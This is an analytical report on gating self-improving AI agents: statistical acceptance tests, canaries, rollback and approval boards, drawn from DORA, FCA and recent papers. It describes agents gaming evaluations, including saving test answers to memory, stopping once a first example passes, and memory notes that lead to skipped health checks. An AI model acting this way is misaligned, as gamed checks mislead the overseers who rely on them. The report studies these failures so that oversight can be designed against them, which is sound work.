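An agent's memory file is like CrowdStrike's detection rules, since both can change what an unchanged program does. A company might require tests and a staged rollout for each new version of its agent, yet let the agent save any sentence to a memory that all later sessions read. A saved line such as "The health check can be skipped" can alter every deployment. The company should base its checks on what a saved item can cause the agent to do, whether the item is a note, a configuration file or code.

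A Microsoft programme also tested each new Windows version of the sensor, but only with the rule files available at the time. The tests could not cover rule files released later, just as an agent's release tests cannot cover memories, skills or updates added afterwards.

The four harmless rules also show that a good record may prove little. Suppose an agent saves the note "the orders database can be wiped between tests". Fifty sessions may use it safely because they all connect to a test copy. The fifty-first connects to the live database, which has the same name. To find this fault before promotion, someone has to test the note in a situation where the difference between the two databases matters. A check of the note's format would miss it. An ordinary unit test would not be enough for a learned skill either, because the skill's effect depends on the model that reads it.

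Canary releases can work for agents if the company assigns a small random share of sessions to the new state. But agents get far fewer tasks than web services get requests. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a week, a 5% canary gets 50 of them. A skill that the agent needs in 2% of sessions would come up about once, and there is a 36% chance that it wouldn't come up at all. The company could run the canary for longer, which would delay promotion, or send it more tasks that need the skill, which would make the test less like normal use.

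The canary sessions also need their own memory store. If they write to the one that all sessions share, the control sessions will soon read those memories and no longer be a valid control group. For the same reason, the company should quarantine whatever the canary sessions save until it has decided whether to adopt the candidate.

A crashed computer is also easier to notice than an agent's bad habit. Monday's deployment procedure would probably do well in a canary that counted only completed deployments, since it finishes faster and fails less often than the correct one. To avoid spreading the shortcut, the company would also have to count skipped checks, uses of administrator credentials and faults that appear days later.

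### What DORA found about outside approval

Many companies also ask people to approve changes before release. Traditionally, a change advisory board from outside the development team meets to review and approve them. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now run by Google, has studied whether such approval makes software more reliable.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software development. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Respondents reported how often their organization released software, how long a change took to reach users, how long recovery from an incident took, and what share of changes caused problems that needed fixing. DORA used these four measures to sort respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers. The median low performer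 reported that 46–60% of changes caused such problems, compared with 0–15% for the median performer in each of the other groups.

DORA found that respondents whose organizations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. It did find support for an indirect harm, in which more approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and larger batches fail more often. A reviewer can easily overlook one bad change among fifty, and after a failure the team has fifty possible causes to check. By contrast, respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

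The 2018 book *Accelerate* reported a similar, earlier DORA finding. Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the failure rate, and the book concludes that such approval is worse than no approval process (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

DORA's 2019 survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether approval boards caused poor performance. The report notes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so the poor performance may have come first. Companies may also use boards mainly for old or critical systems, where changes are riskier. If those systems fail no more often than others, their boards may be preventing some failures. DORA controlled for industry, company size and respondents' experience, but lists no control for how risky the software was.

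The measures bias the result against boards. Two of the four are the frequency of releases and the time a change takes to reach users, so a board that delays releases worsens a team's score even if it prevents failures. The failure rate counts an hour of slow service and the loss of a customer database as one failure each, so a board that prevented only the worst accidents might barely lower it.

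The sample is another weakness. DORA acknowledges that it probably reached mostly people familiar with DevOps, an approach that favours frequent, automated releases and light approval. The report's stated 3% margin of error would be valid for a random sample, but this sample was not random. All the answers were self-reported. The finding that outside approval slows delivery is still credible, since waiting for a meeting takes time. The finding that it does not improve reliability is less certain, but it is still a reason to question the assumption that a second approval makes a change safe.

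DORA's *Streamlining change approval* currently recommends having a colleague review each change during development and using automated tests to find faults early. The peer review preserves segregation of duties, the rule that nobody may approve their own change. The same rule would bar an agent from approving its own skills.

AI has since increased the number of changes awaiting review. The growth in Spotify's monthly code changes led the company to reassess its testing and rollback capacity (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). Some teams report pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability (Pogorelec, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, 2026). In DORA's 2025 research, AI adoption was associated with faster but often less stable delivery (Harvey, *DORA 2025*, 2025). DORA is not running its annual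 survey in 2026 (Circei, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, 2026), so it will have no new figures this year on how the latest coding agents have affected stability.

### Approval for changes that can't be undone

The FCA's review of more than a million changes from 2019 offers some evidence for governance, though not clearly for approval boards. Changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the high-severity ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. The FCA found that firms with strong governance and risk management had more successful changes. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did too, which agrees with DORA's findings on large batches.

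The boards in the review approved over 90% of major changes, and some had not rejected a single one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Yet major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. The FCA suggested that boards may work more like flight control than quality assurance, by keeping changes from colliding. For instance, one team might plan to move a database on the same night that another plans to update the software that uses it. A high approval rate can also mean that teams prepare more carefully because they expect questions, but a board that never refuses anything is probably a poor safeguard against a bad change.

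Prior approval is most justified for changes with irreversible effects. Canary releases limit how many users a fault reaches, and rollback limits how long it lasts, but neither recovers leaked information. Google notes that its calculations of canary risk leave out harms such as data leaks. If a new skill sent customer records to the wrong address, a 5% canary at a company with 20,000 customers could expose the records of 1,000 people before anyone stopped it. Delaying the release by a day for a careful review would do much less harm.

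Reviewers and canaries also find different faults. A board would probably have approved CrowdStrike's July update, which resembled four earlier updates that had worked and had passed its automatic check. The mismatch was in sensor code from February, which the board would have had little reason to inspect. An engineer would notice the administrator login in Monday's deployment file on a first reading, but a canary might show faster deployments with no errors.

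DORA's guidance allows for this kind of review. It advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and warns against reviewing every change the same way, because reviewers then have too little time for the changes that need close attention. It also keeps a role for boards in coordinating teams and in decisions that weigh speed against business risk.

A company running an agent could rely on automatic checks and a canary release for memories, skills and updates whose effects it can reverse. A person would have to approve any that could lead the agent to delete data, spend money or send information outside the company. That person could be the owner of the affected service or, in some agent products, the user. The company would still need to run automated tests on these, because a reviewer may not foresee what the agent will do with an instruction.

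## Statistical acceptance rules and the drift that repeated approval allows

Automated tests sometimes pass a bad update by chance, and the more updates are tested, the more likely it is that at least one bad one passes. Suppose a company tests 50 new skills that make no difference to its agent, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an improvement. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one useless skill passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. On average, 2.5 of the 50 will pass.

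An agent can also get worse even when every test result is correct. Suppose it completes 90% of its tasks, and the gate accepts any candidate within a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points. If ten updates in a row each lower its completion rate by 2 points, the gate will correctly accept all ten, and the agent will end up completing 70% of its tasks.

Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be nearly as good as an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, successive approved drugs can become gradually less effective, a decline called bio-creep.

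### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether bio-creep would also affect the automatic updates that the FDA had proposed allowing that year. They simulated diagnostic software with two measures of performance, sensitivity and specificity. A candidate f′ is acceptable compared with an earlier version f if it meets both of these conditions, where mₖ is the score on measure k and εₖ is the margin:

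- mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for both measures, so neither falls by more than the margin.
- mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one measure, so something improves.

The margin has a purpose. Without it, the gate would have to reject an update that detects many more sick patients at the cost of a few extra false alarms. But a series of updates can meet both conditions every time and still make the software worse. In one simulation the margin was 0.05, and each proposed update lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, with the measures taking turns. Starting from 0.8 on both, the scores would develop like this:

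| Approved updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
| 40 | 0.5500 | 0.5500 |

Every version is acceptable compared with the one just before it, but each pair of updates worsens both measures by 0.0125, and 40 updates worsen them by 0.25. If the gate also compares each candidate with all earlier approved versions, it will reject the second update, because the original is better than the result on both measures.

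Comparing candidates with only the original and latest versions allows software that has improved to lose those gains. With a 3-point margin, a device that has risen from 80% to 90% could fall to 77% in small steps. Comparing each candidate with every approved version would keep it from falling below 87%. If there is only one measure, this is the same as comparing each candidate with the best version approved so far.

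### Six approval policies compared

Feng and colleagues tested six policies. One approved every candidate, and another approved nothing after the original version. Two more compared each candidate at a 5% error rate, one with the latest version and the other with the original. The last two compared each candidate with all earlier approved versions and limited errors over time. One of these limited the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limited bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements.

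The table gives sensitivity, averaged over 50 simulated runs. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| Policy | Steady deterioration: final score | Alternating rises and falls: final score | Large improvements: average score over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
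| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

The steady-deterioration scenario used the alternating pattern described above. When candidates were compared with the latest version, about nine updates were approved in 200 time steps, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. The decline was slower than in the worked example because each candidate's small gain also had to pass a statistical test, and most did not.

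Comparing each candidate with the original version prevented that decline but did badly when candidates first improved and then alternately worsened and recovered. The original was weak in that scenario, so later versions could lose much of their progress and still beat it. This policy approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced. A company that checks its agent only against the first release would face the same problem after a year of good updates.

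The two policies with error limits avoided both failures but were slower to adopt large improvements. All the policies that allowed updates finished that scenario at about 80%, so the error limits mainly caused delay. These results come from simple simulated classifiers, and an agent's performance is less predictable. But the arithmetic behind the decline isn't specific to medicine, and a skill library could decline in the same way if one measure were speed and the other success.

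### How an error budget works

An error budget is the total chance of wrong approvals allowed across a series of decisions. Feng and colleagues define a bad approval as one where the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. Their policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each new candidate's tests use part of the 0.2, and that part becomes available again once the tests leave the window.

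The policy compares a candidate with earlier versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. A bad candidate can pass only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so the risk of accepting it is no higher than the error rate for that single comparison. Comparing a candidate with ten earlier versions therefore doesn't use ten times as much of the error budget.

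A window of 15 steps lets the policy keep approving new versions, but bad approvals may accumulate over many windows. With an unlimited window, the policy would use up its budget without getting any back, and could eventually approve almost nothing. The policy that limits the ratio of bad approvals gains extra budget each time a new version proves better than the last benchmark. When candidates improved only slowly, it rarely gained any, and the two policies performed alike.

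### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites part of itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are impractical for a system whose performance depends on noisy results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test, which requires evidence that the new version is strictly better than the current one. The test allows no margin for small losses that could build up.

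The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and runs the candidate and the incumbent on randomly drawn tasks, one at a time. After each task, the tester multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's and λ is the fraction staked. With λ = 0.5, the wealth grows by half when only the candidate succeeds, halves when only the incumbent succeeds, and stays the same when they do equally well.

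The gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches that level is at most α. The tester can therefore check the results after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would raise the error rate.

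The budget determines α for each test. In one of Wu and colleagues' schedules, the k-th test has αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. With λ = 0.5, a candidate in the first test needs 10 wins in a row to reach the required wealth of 40. In the tenth test, it needs 19 in a row to reach 2,200.

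Under this rule, the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most 5%, compared with 92% in the example of the 50 skills. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The tester fixes the candidate and its share of the budget before drawing the test tasks.
- Failed and interrupted tests count against the budget, and restarting the system does not reset it.
- The agent cannot change the tests, the test data or the record of spending.
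- The measure of success stays the same from one update to the next.

### What the strict budget costs

Wu and colleagues first tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a program that estimates 36 integrals, where each candidate changes how finely the program divides the curves. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. When a quick screening on eight tasks was the only test, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one harmful change. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, none adopted a useless or harmful change. Final success rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons.

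A simpler gate, which gave every test the same 5% error rate and had no overall budget, also made no errors and reached 77.7%, with slightly fewer comparisons. So this experiment supports testing each candidate carefully, but not adding an overall budget.

The budget did reduce errors in a second set of simulations, which used artificial gains and losses. With it, at most 0.2% of runs adopted any update that brought no improvement, compared with 3.35–3.95% under the simpler gate. Almost all the difference came from updates with no effect, because harmful ones were rare under both gates. Where even the best candidates brought only modest gains, the strict budget also blocked most of them. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only 0.3 improvements per run in those settings, while the simpler gate accepted about 1.3.

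Better statistics could recover only part of this loss. With at most 512 observations, the method had a 4.6% chance of recognizing a modest improvement in the tenth test. The best possible test with the same error rate would have had a 14.6% chance. To exceed that, the company would need more test tasks or a looser error budget.

The method has also guided the training of a real image classifier, but only for two decisions. Each confirmation test used 25,000 paired comparisons. The first candidate was about 12 points more accurate than the incumbent, and the gate accepted it. The second was 0.43 points better in development but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, it was only 0.04 points better. Wu and colleagues no longer claim certified improvements for some of their earlier results, including one on a simulated lunar lander, because the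 published statistical bounds do not support them.

### A version for coding agents

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adapted the method to changes in a coding agent's instructions and step limits. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks with matching random seeds and calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain that stays valid however often someone checks it. It subtracts a penalty from this bound for how far the change shifts the distribution of rewards, because an edited agent may behave differently enough to make the comparison less reliable. The gate accepts the candidate if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss.

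The original Statistical Gödel Machine's budget schedule required fixing the number of tests in advance. Sengupta's schedule does not, but its formula gives about 61% of the budget to the first test and about 12% to the second.

Sengupta tested the system on 52 real software bugs. In the run with only this gate switched on, the gate accepted no changes, so the agent's configuration was effectively the same as in the control run. That run still solved 36 bugs, while the control solved 29. The complete system solved 34, but because two runs of the same agent differed by seven, its gain of five over the control could be chance.

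The complete system ran without this gate because one round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other components together. Sengupta also says that the combination has not been proved safe, because the agent influences which changes the gate receives and which data it uses.

### TRUST and the share of bad updates

A rule meant to prevent even one mistake over an agent's lifetime must be very strict. *PACE* (2026) instead uses a betting test to control the error rate of each decision separately. When its developers tried a correction across rounds, it was so cautious that it sometimes missed the genuine improvement.

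*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a method called TRUST, which limits the false evolution rate. This rate is the expected share of accepted updates that perform worse than the incumbent by at least a set margin, ε. If an agent accepts 20 updates and one is this bad, the share is 5%. The main experiments used a limit of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points.

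TRUST also uses a betting test, and accepts a candidate when the evidence against a loss of ε or more reaches 1/α. It sets α by multiplying the round's share of the 30% budget by the number of accepted updates plus one. Dividing the budget equally over 30 rounds gives each round 1%, so before any acceptance α is 1% and the evidence must reach 100. After four acceptances, α is 5% and the evidence must reach only 20. The test can be less strict then because one bad update among many has less effect on the overall proportion of bad updates.

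A language model reads the proposed change and the history of earlier ones, then adjusts that round's share of the budget so that a promising candidate gets an easier test. A bad adjustment can waste the budget, but the guarantee still holds because the model sets the share before testing starts and cannot exceed the budget.

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a "greedy" gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher on the validation tasks. They also included PACE and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The agents answered questions from Wikipedia articles, solved reading problems that required reasoning, and wrote programs. These are averages over six combinations of task and model, with five runs of 30 rounds in each:

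| Gate | Gain on held-out tasks | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein) | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

TRUST's final scores were only slightly better than the greedy gate's, but scores fell much less along the way. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points with the greedy gate and less than 0.1 with TRUST.

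One change that the greedy gate accepted shows how such drops happen. The change made the agent stop work once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, which raised the average from 60.5% to 64.5%. But on 300 held-out problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also found that a statistical gate can prevent many regressions. They compared it with a simpler gate, which keeps any edit to an agent's skill document that raises the average validation score. The statistical gate had a lower regression rate in 19 of 20 settings and the same rate in the other.

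The comparison in the table puts the Statistical Gödel Machine at a disadvantage, because Gao and colleagues did not use its betting test and based each decision on at most 40 tasks. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for the Hoeffding version, a candidate would need a measured gain of about 32 points to pass the first round and 52 points to pass the thirtieth, which few real updates achieve.

The gains were also large because Gao and colleagues started the agents with deliberately bad instructions, such as always answering with the first title on the page. Correcting these faults produces large, easily detected improvements. An agent that already works well would have fewer such improvements to make, so a strict gate might accept almost nothing.

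### How the margin lets bio-creep back in

TRUST compares each candidate only with the incumbent, and its guarantee does not cover losses smaller than the margin. With a 10-point margin, five updates that each lower the agent's score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, and none would count toward the false evolution rate. Sengupta's gate has the same weakness if its permitted loss is above zero. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this by requiring every update to be an improvement.

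Gao and colleagues' results show the problem in practice. When they widened the margin from 10 to 15 points on the Wikipedia questions and kept the 30% limit, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement rose from 10% to 57.7%. The average largest drop rose from 0.02 to 5.3 points, while the final gain stayed almost the same. TRUST accepted no updates when the margin was zero.

A company could keep a small margin for losses and also compare each candidate with the best earlier version, as Feng and colleagues' work suggests. Small losses could still occur occasionally, but they could not accumulate. The extra comparison takes more test runs, especially if the underlying model has changed and old results no longer apply.

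### Guarantees for a single measure

Each of these guarantees covers only what the test measures. A test that counts only completed deployments could certify Monday's shortcut as an improvement, and the certificate would be statistically valid. It would also pass a series of real improvements that together gave the agent a dangerous capability.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. For example, an agent with a new skill could complete more tasks but occasionally delete a database. A separate test for each serious harm would help, but each test would need its own share of the error budget and enough tasks to reveal rare failures.

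### Running out of fresh tasks

Test tasks lose their value once the agent or its developers have learned from the results. Gao and colleagues showed this with a greedy gate that used the same 20 questions to suggest changes and to judge them. Over ten rounds, the score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. The score on separate test questions rose by 5.1 points after the first round, but by the tenth it was 2.2 points below its starting level.

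The agent's memory was part of the cause. After getting a question about a Lady Gaga remix wrong, the agent saved the entire question with the correct answer. When the same question came up in the next validation test, the agent retrieved the saved answer and got full marks. The gate counted this as an improvement, although the agent had learned nothing about how to answer other questions.

Fresh random draws from a fixed pool do not solve this problem. Wu and colleagues show that such draws can give a valid result for the pool, even when some items have appeared before. But an agent that has memorized the pool really does perform better on it, and the result is weak evidence of how it will perform on new tasks.

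*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers another option, which is to tell developers only whether each update passed. Ten yes or no answers can produce at most 1,024 different histories, so a statistician can correct for the ways in which the developer might have adapted to them. Full scores and lists of failed tasks reveal much more, but an agent needs them to improve.

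TRUST reuses a pool of 200 tasks and requires stronger evidence when a task has appeared before. The user has to guess how large this correction should be, since Gao and colleagues offer no method for finding the right size from the data. The guarantee fails if the correction is too small. In the experiments on Wikipedia questions, 23.3% of accepted updates brought no improvement when no correction was used, compared with 10% under a small correction. Larger corrections eliminated these errors but reduced the final gain from 11.6 points to between 2.8 and 7.1.

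Using new tasks for each test avoids the guesswork but takes many tasks and a lot of agent time. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for the simple Hoeffding test, about 13,000 paired tasks would be enough to give the tenth test an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. More efficient tests can need far fewer, particularly if both versions give the same result on most tasks. But a coding task may take an agent an hour, while an image classifier handles thousands of images in a minute. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the costs of verification and evaluation determine how far an agent can reliably improve itself when its underlying model stays fixed.

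### When the environment changes

The guarantees also assume that the test tasks resemble the agent's future work. Feng and colleagues simulated a changing environment in which every candidate was worse than the incumbent on average but better at certain times. Their policy that limits bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated. Candidates had passed during their good periods and stayed in use afterwards.

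The policy made almost no bad approvals under milder changes, when the performance of all versions rose and fell together and a worse candidate stayed worse. The danger comes from changes that reverse the ranking. For a coding agent, that could happen when the company replaces its main testing tool or receives a new underlying model. Starting a new budget after each such change would restore the gate's ability to approve updates, but the old lifetime guarantee would no longer hold.

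### A gate that rejects everything

A gate can satisfy any limit on wrong approvals by approving nothing. In Wu and colleagues' integration experiment, rejecting every change produced no wrong approvals but left the success rate at 47.2%, about 30 percentage points below the rate reached with careful testing. The company therefore needs to know how many good updates the gate rejects, as well as how many bad ones it accepts.

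*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no automatic procedure that always reaches a decision can guarantee both that it never accepts a non-improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. The proof uses programs that refer to themselves, and the result extends to randomized gates with a limited error rate. A procedure can avoid this limit by trying every candidate if there are finitely many and each evaluation has a fixed length. Most practical gates meet these conditions, but the guarantee then covers only the bounded test, which may not reflect everything the agent will do later.

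Missing many improvements may be tolerable. TRUST rejected about 86% of the improving candidates in its experiments and still had the highest average gain, probably because several candidates would have corrected the same fault. Feng and colleagues similarly found that when software kept learning from new data, a policy that missed small improvements could approve a later version that combined them. But an agent that finds a useful skill only once might not get another chance to adopt it.

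Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. An agent that changes every week would probably need such reviews more often.

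## Performance tests before a new skill becomes the default

Several research teams have built gates that run an agent with and without a new skill and promote the skill only if the results are good enough. The most direct comparison between such a gate and rollback comes from tests on a simulated robot. The robot's skills are neural networks, which nobody can review by reading, so the gate can use only test results.

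### Ordinary code and learned skills

A learned skill is less predictable than an ordinary function. A function that converts dollars to euros at a fixed rate of 0.9 can be unit tested, because if it correctly turns 100 dollars into 90 euros once, it will do so every time. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that a retrained robot skill has no changelog and that its behaviour shifts with every round of training. Even the same version may insert a peg on one attempt and miss the hole on the next. A tester therefore has to run it many times to estimate its average performance, and the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

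Skills written as text are easier to inspect, but reading one won't show how often a model will follow it correctly or whether the model will apply it to tasks where it doesn't belong. If the skill includes a script, a unit test can check the script, but it still takes repeated trials to find out whether the agent runs it at the right moment.

### A gate and rollback on the same robot

In Qin and colleagues' experiment, two simulated robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole. Four neural networks took turns controlling the arms, and each round of training produced new versions of them. The researchers ran 13 rounds with each of four random seeds, the numbers that start the random processes used in training. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 they replaced the new version with a damaged one, made by adding random noise to the networks' parameters. They did this under three policies, so each policy faced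 12 injected regressions:

- No gate: every candidate becomes the default.
- Gate: the candidate and the incumbent each run on 30 fresh held-out episodes. The candidate becomes the default if its average reward is no more than 10% below the incumbent's.
- Rollback: every candidate becomes the default, but the previous version returns if the reward in use drops more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

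Qin and colleagues used reward because it gives partial credit for progress towards the goal. Complete insertions were often so rare that, if only those counted, a damaged version and its predecessor could both score zero.

| Policy | Regressions stopped or reversed | Average drop in reward when the damage occurred | Undamaged candidates rejected or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 of 12 | 14.5% | None |
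| Gate | 12 of 12 | No drop | 22.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | None |

The gate's perfect record came from an easy test, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the amount of noise so that the damage would clearly exceed the gate's tolerance. The damaged versions scored 16.0% to 36.4% below the incumbent, so a gate with a 10% tolerance was almost certain to reject them. It would often have passed a version that was 9% worse, which leaves room for bio-creep.

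The gate rejected no undamaged candidates on two seeds, but 40% and 50% on the others. Some of those rejected may have been worse, since ordinary training can also make an agent worse. Nobody checked them independently, so the experiment doesn't show how many useful updates the gate blocked. The gate also needed 60 extra episodes per round.

Rollback can act only after the damage has reached users, so the initial drop was about as large as with no protection. It didn't noticeably speed up recovery either, because further training usually restored the reward after about one more round, with or without rollback. Rollback would probably be more useful for a text skill, which stays the same until someone edits it.

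### Why rollback missed one seed

All three regressions that rollback missed occurred on the same seed. The detector measured reward drops of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within its 15% tolerance. The 12 injections therefore amount to only four independent runs, so the catch rate of 9 in 12 is a rough estimate.

Qin and colleagues then added different amounts of noise to the final version from each seed. The detector gave no false alarms in 12 tests of undamaged versions, but it missed all the milder damage, including one case with an average loss of 12.7%. At the noise level of the main experiment, two seeds had average losses of about 18%, close enough to the trigger that ordinary variation determined whether rollback happened.

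A lower trigger would catch smaller losses but cause more false alarms. Qin and colleagues conclude that the gate should come first, with rollback as a backup for whatever it misses. They tested the two separately, so it is still unknown how well they work together.

### An old version in a new environment

Rolling back a web service usually restores a program that is known to work. A robot skill restored to its old parameters, however, may no longer perform as it did if the robot's surroundings have changed.

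A software upgrade can have this effect on language agents. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) studied agents that work through websites. The agents learned to use version 15.7 of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and then worked on two later versions. The agents in the comparison systems scored 10.6 to 14.4 percentage points lower with their old saved experience than with experience gathered on the new version.

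SKILL.nb itself lost 1.7 points on one later version and gained 0.6 on the other. It stores each workflow as a notebook. Each step can have executable code, checks to run before and after it, and plain-language instructions. If a check fails because a page has changed, the agent can follow that step's instructions instead of its code. A company that rolls back to last month's skills should therefore test them on today's systems, even though they passed a gate at the time.

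### The shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues also built a safety shield that checked each command before the robot carried it out. They sent the robot unsafe commands, such as moving towards the edge of its workspace, in 50 episodes per task with the shield on and 50 with it off. The shield prevented 98% to 100% of violations on five single-arm tasks. It prevented 34.9% on the two-arm task, because it monitored only one arm.

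The shield achieved this mostly by keeping the robot still. Its settings included a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, 26 centimetres across including the safety margin. Whenever the arm was in the zone, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros, which blocked even movements that would have taken the arm out. Depending on the task, it discarded between 75% and 100% of all commands.

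The robot completed none of the six tasks with the shield on, but it also never succeeded at five of them with the shield off, and four of those five used untrained controllers. On the sixth, the two-arm task, success fell from 2% to zero with the shield on. The share of discarded commands is much stronger evidence than these success rates, which prove little on their own.

An earlier test had missed the problem because it recorded violations, blocked commands and delay, but not success. In that test, the shield also blocked every command because a wiring fault always gave it the same default arm position, which was inside the forbidden zone. The violation count could not reveal either fault, because a shield that blocks every command records no violations.

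A gate for a coding agent could fail in the same way. If it counted only skipped health checks and uses of administrator credentials, a skill that made the agent refuse every deployment would pass. Qin and colleagues recommend collecting evidence that a safety mechanism acted and that the system still works. They also suggest trying the safety limits on a run known to be good before testing them against attacks. For the coding agent, that could mean a few routine deployments that should succeed.

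### Promotion rules in three language-agent systems

Three systems for language agents save skills as text and test each change before adopting it. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a library of skills shared by many users. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines skills with a growing collection of notes about what worked and what failed.

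| System | Test tasks | Condition for promotion | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillClaw | Relevant tasks from that day's sessions | The new version does better than the current one | The system keeps a record but does not deploy the change |
| FinSkillOps | Target questions with the same type of error, a protected suite, and questions outside the skill's scope | More correct target answers, no loss of a correct protected answer, and no activation outside its scope | The system logs the result, and a revised version may be tried later |
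| WikiSkill | A fixed validation set of 10 to 40 tasks | A higher score than the best so far | The old skills return, but the notes stay |

All three rules measure usefulness, so a skill that completes more tasks by harmful means could pass.

### SkillClaw's claim that skills cannot get worse

SkillClaw collects records of users' sessions during the day. A language model searches these records for repeated failures and rewrites the skills involved. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on users' idle machines, and the model compares their success and stability. Users receive the accepted changes the next day.

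Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days. The same model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, wrote the changes and judged them. Counting one proposal per category per night, the system proposed new skill text 19 times and accepted it six times. Scores rose in all four categories, but some of the gains are hard to credit to the skills:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain that followed a night with no new skill text |
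|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | None |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 4.6 of 11.8 points |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% | None |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% | All 8 points |

Ma and colleagues argue that the deployed skill pool "does not degrade over time", since the system accepts only improvements. That would follow if the test measured every effect of a change without error, but their own results suggest that it doesn't. On the third night for the search category and the fourth for safety, the system retested skills it was already using, got a higher score and recorded the result as an acceptance. The reported score rose the next day. The text of the skills hadn't changed, so chance is the most likely explanation, although some tasks also depend on outside services that may have changed. On each of the three previous nights, the system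 had accepted new safety text, but the safety score had stayed at 24%.

Keeping only the best score can make an agent appear to improve by chance alone. If an agent's true success rate is 30% and its test scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of six tests of the same skills will average about 35%. A record of best scores also can't fall when the skills get worse. The reported score for social interaction stayed at exactly 60.34% for five days, which suggests that Ma and colleagues carried it forward instead of measuring it again each day.

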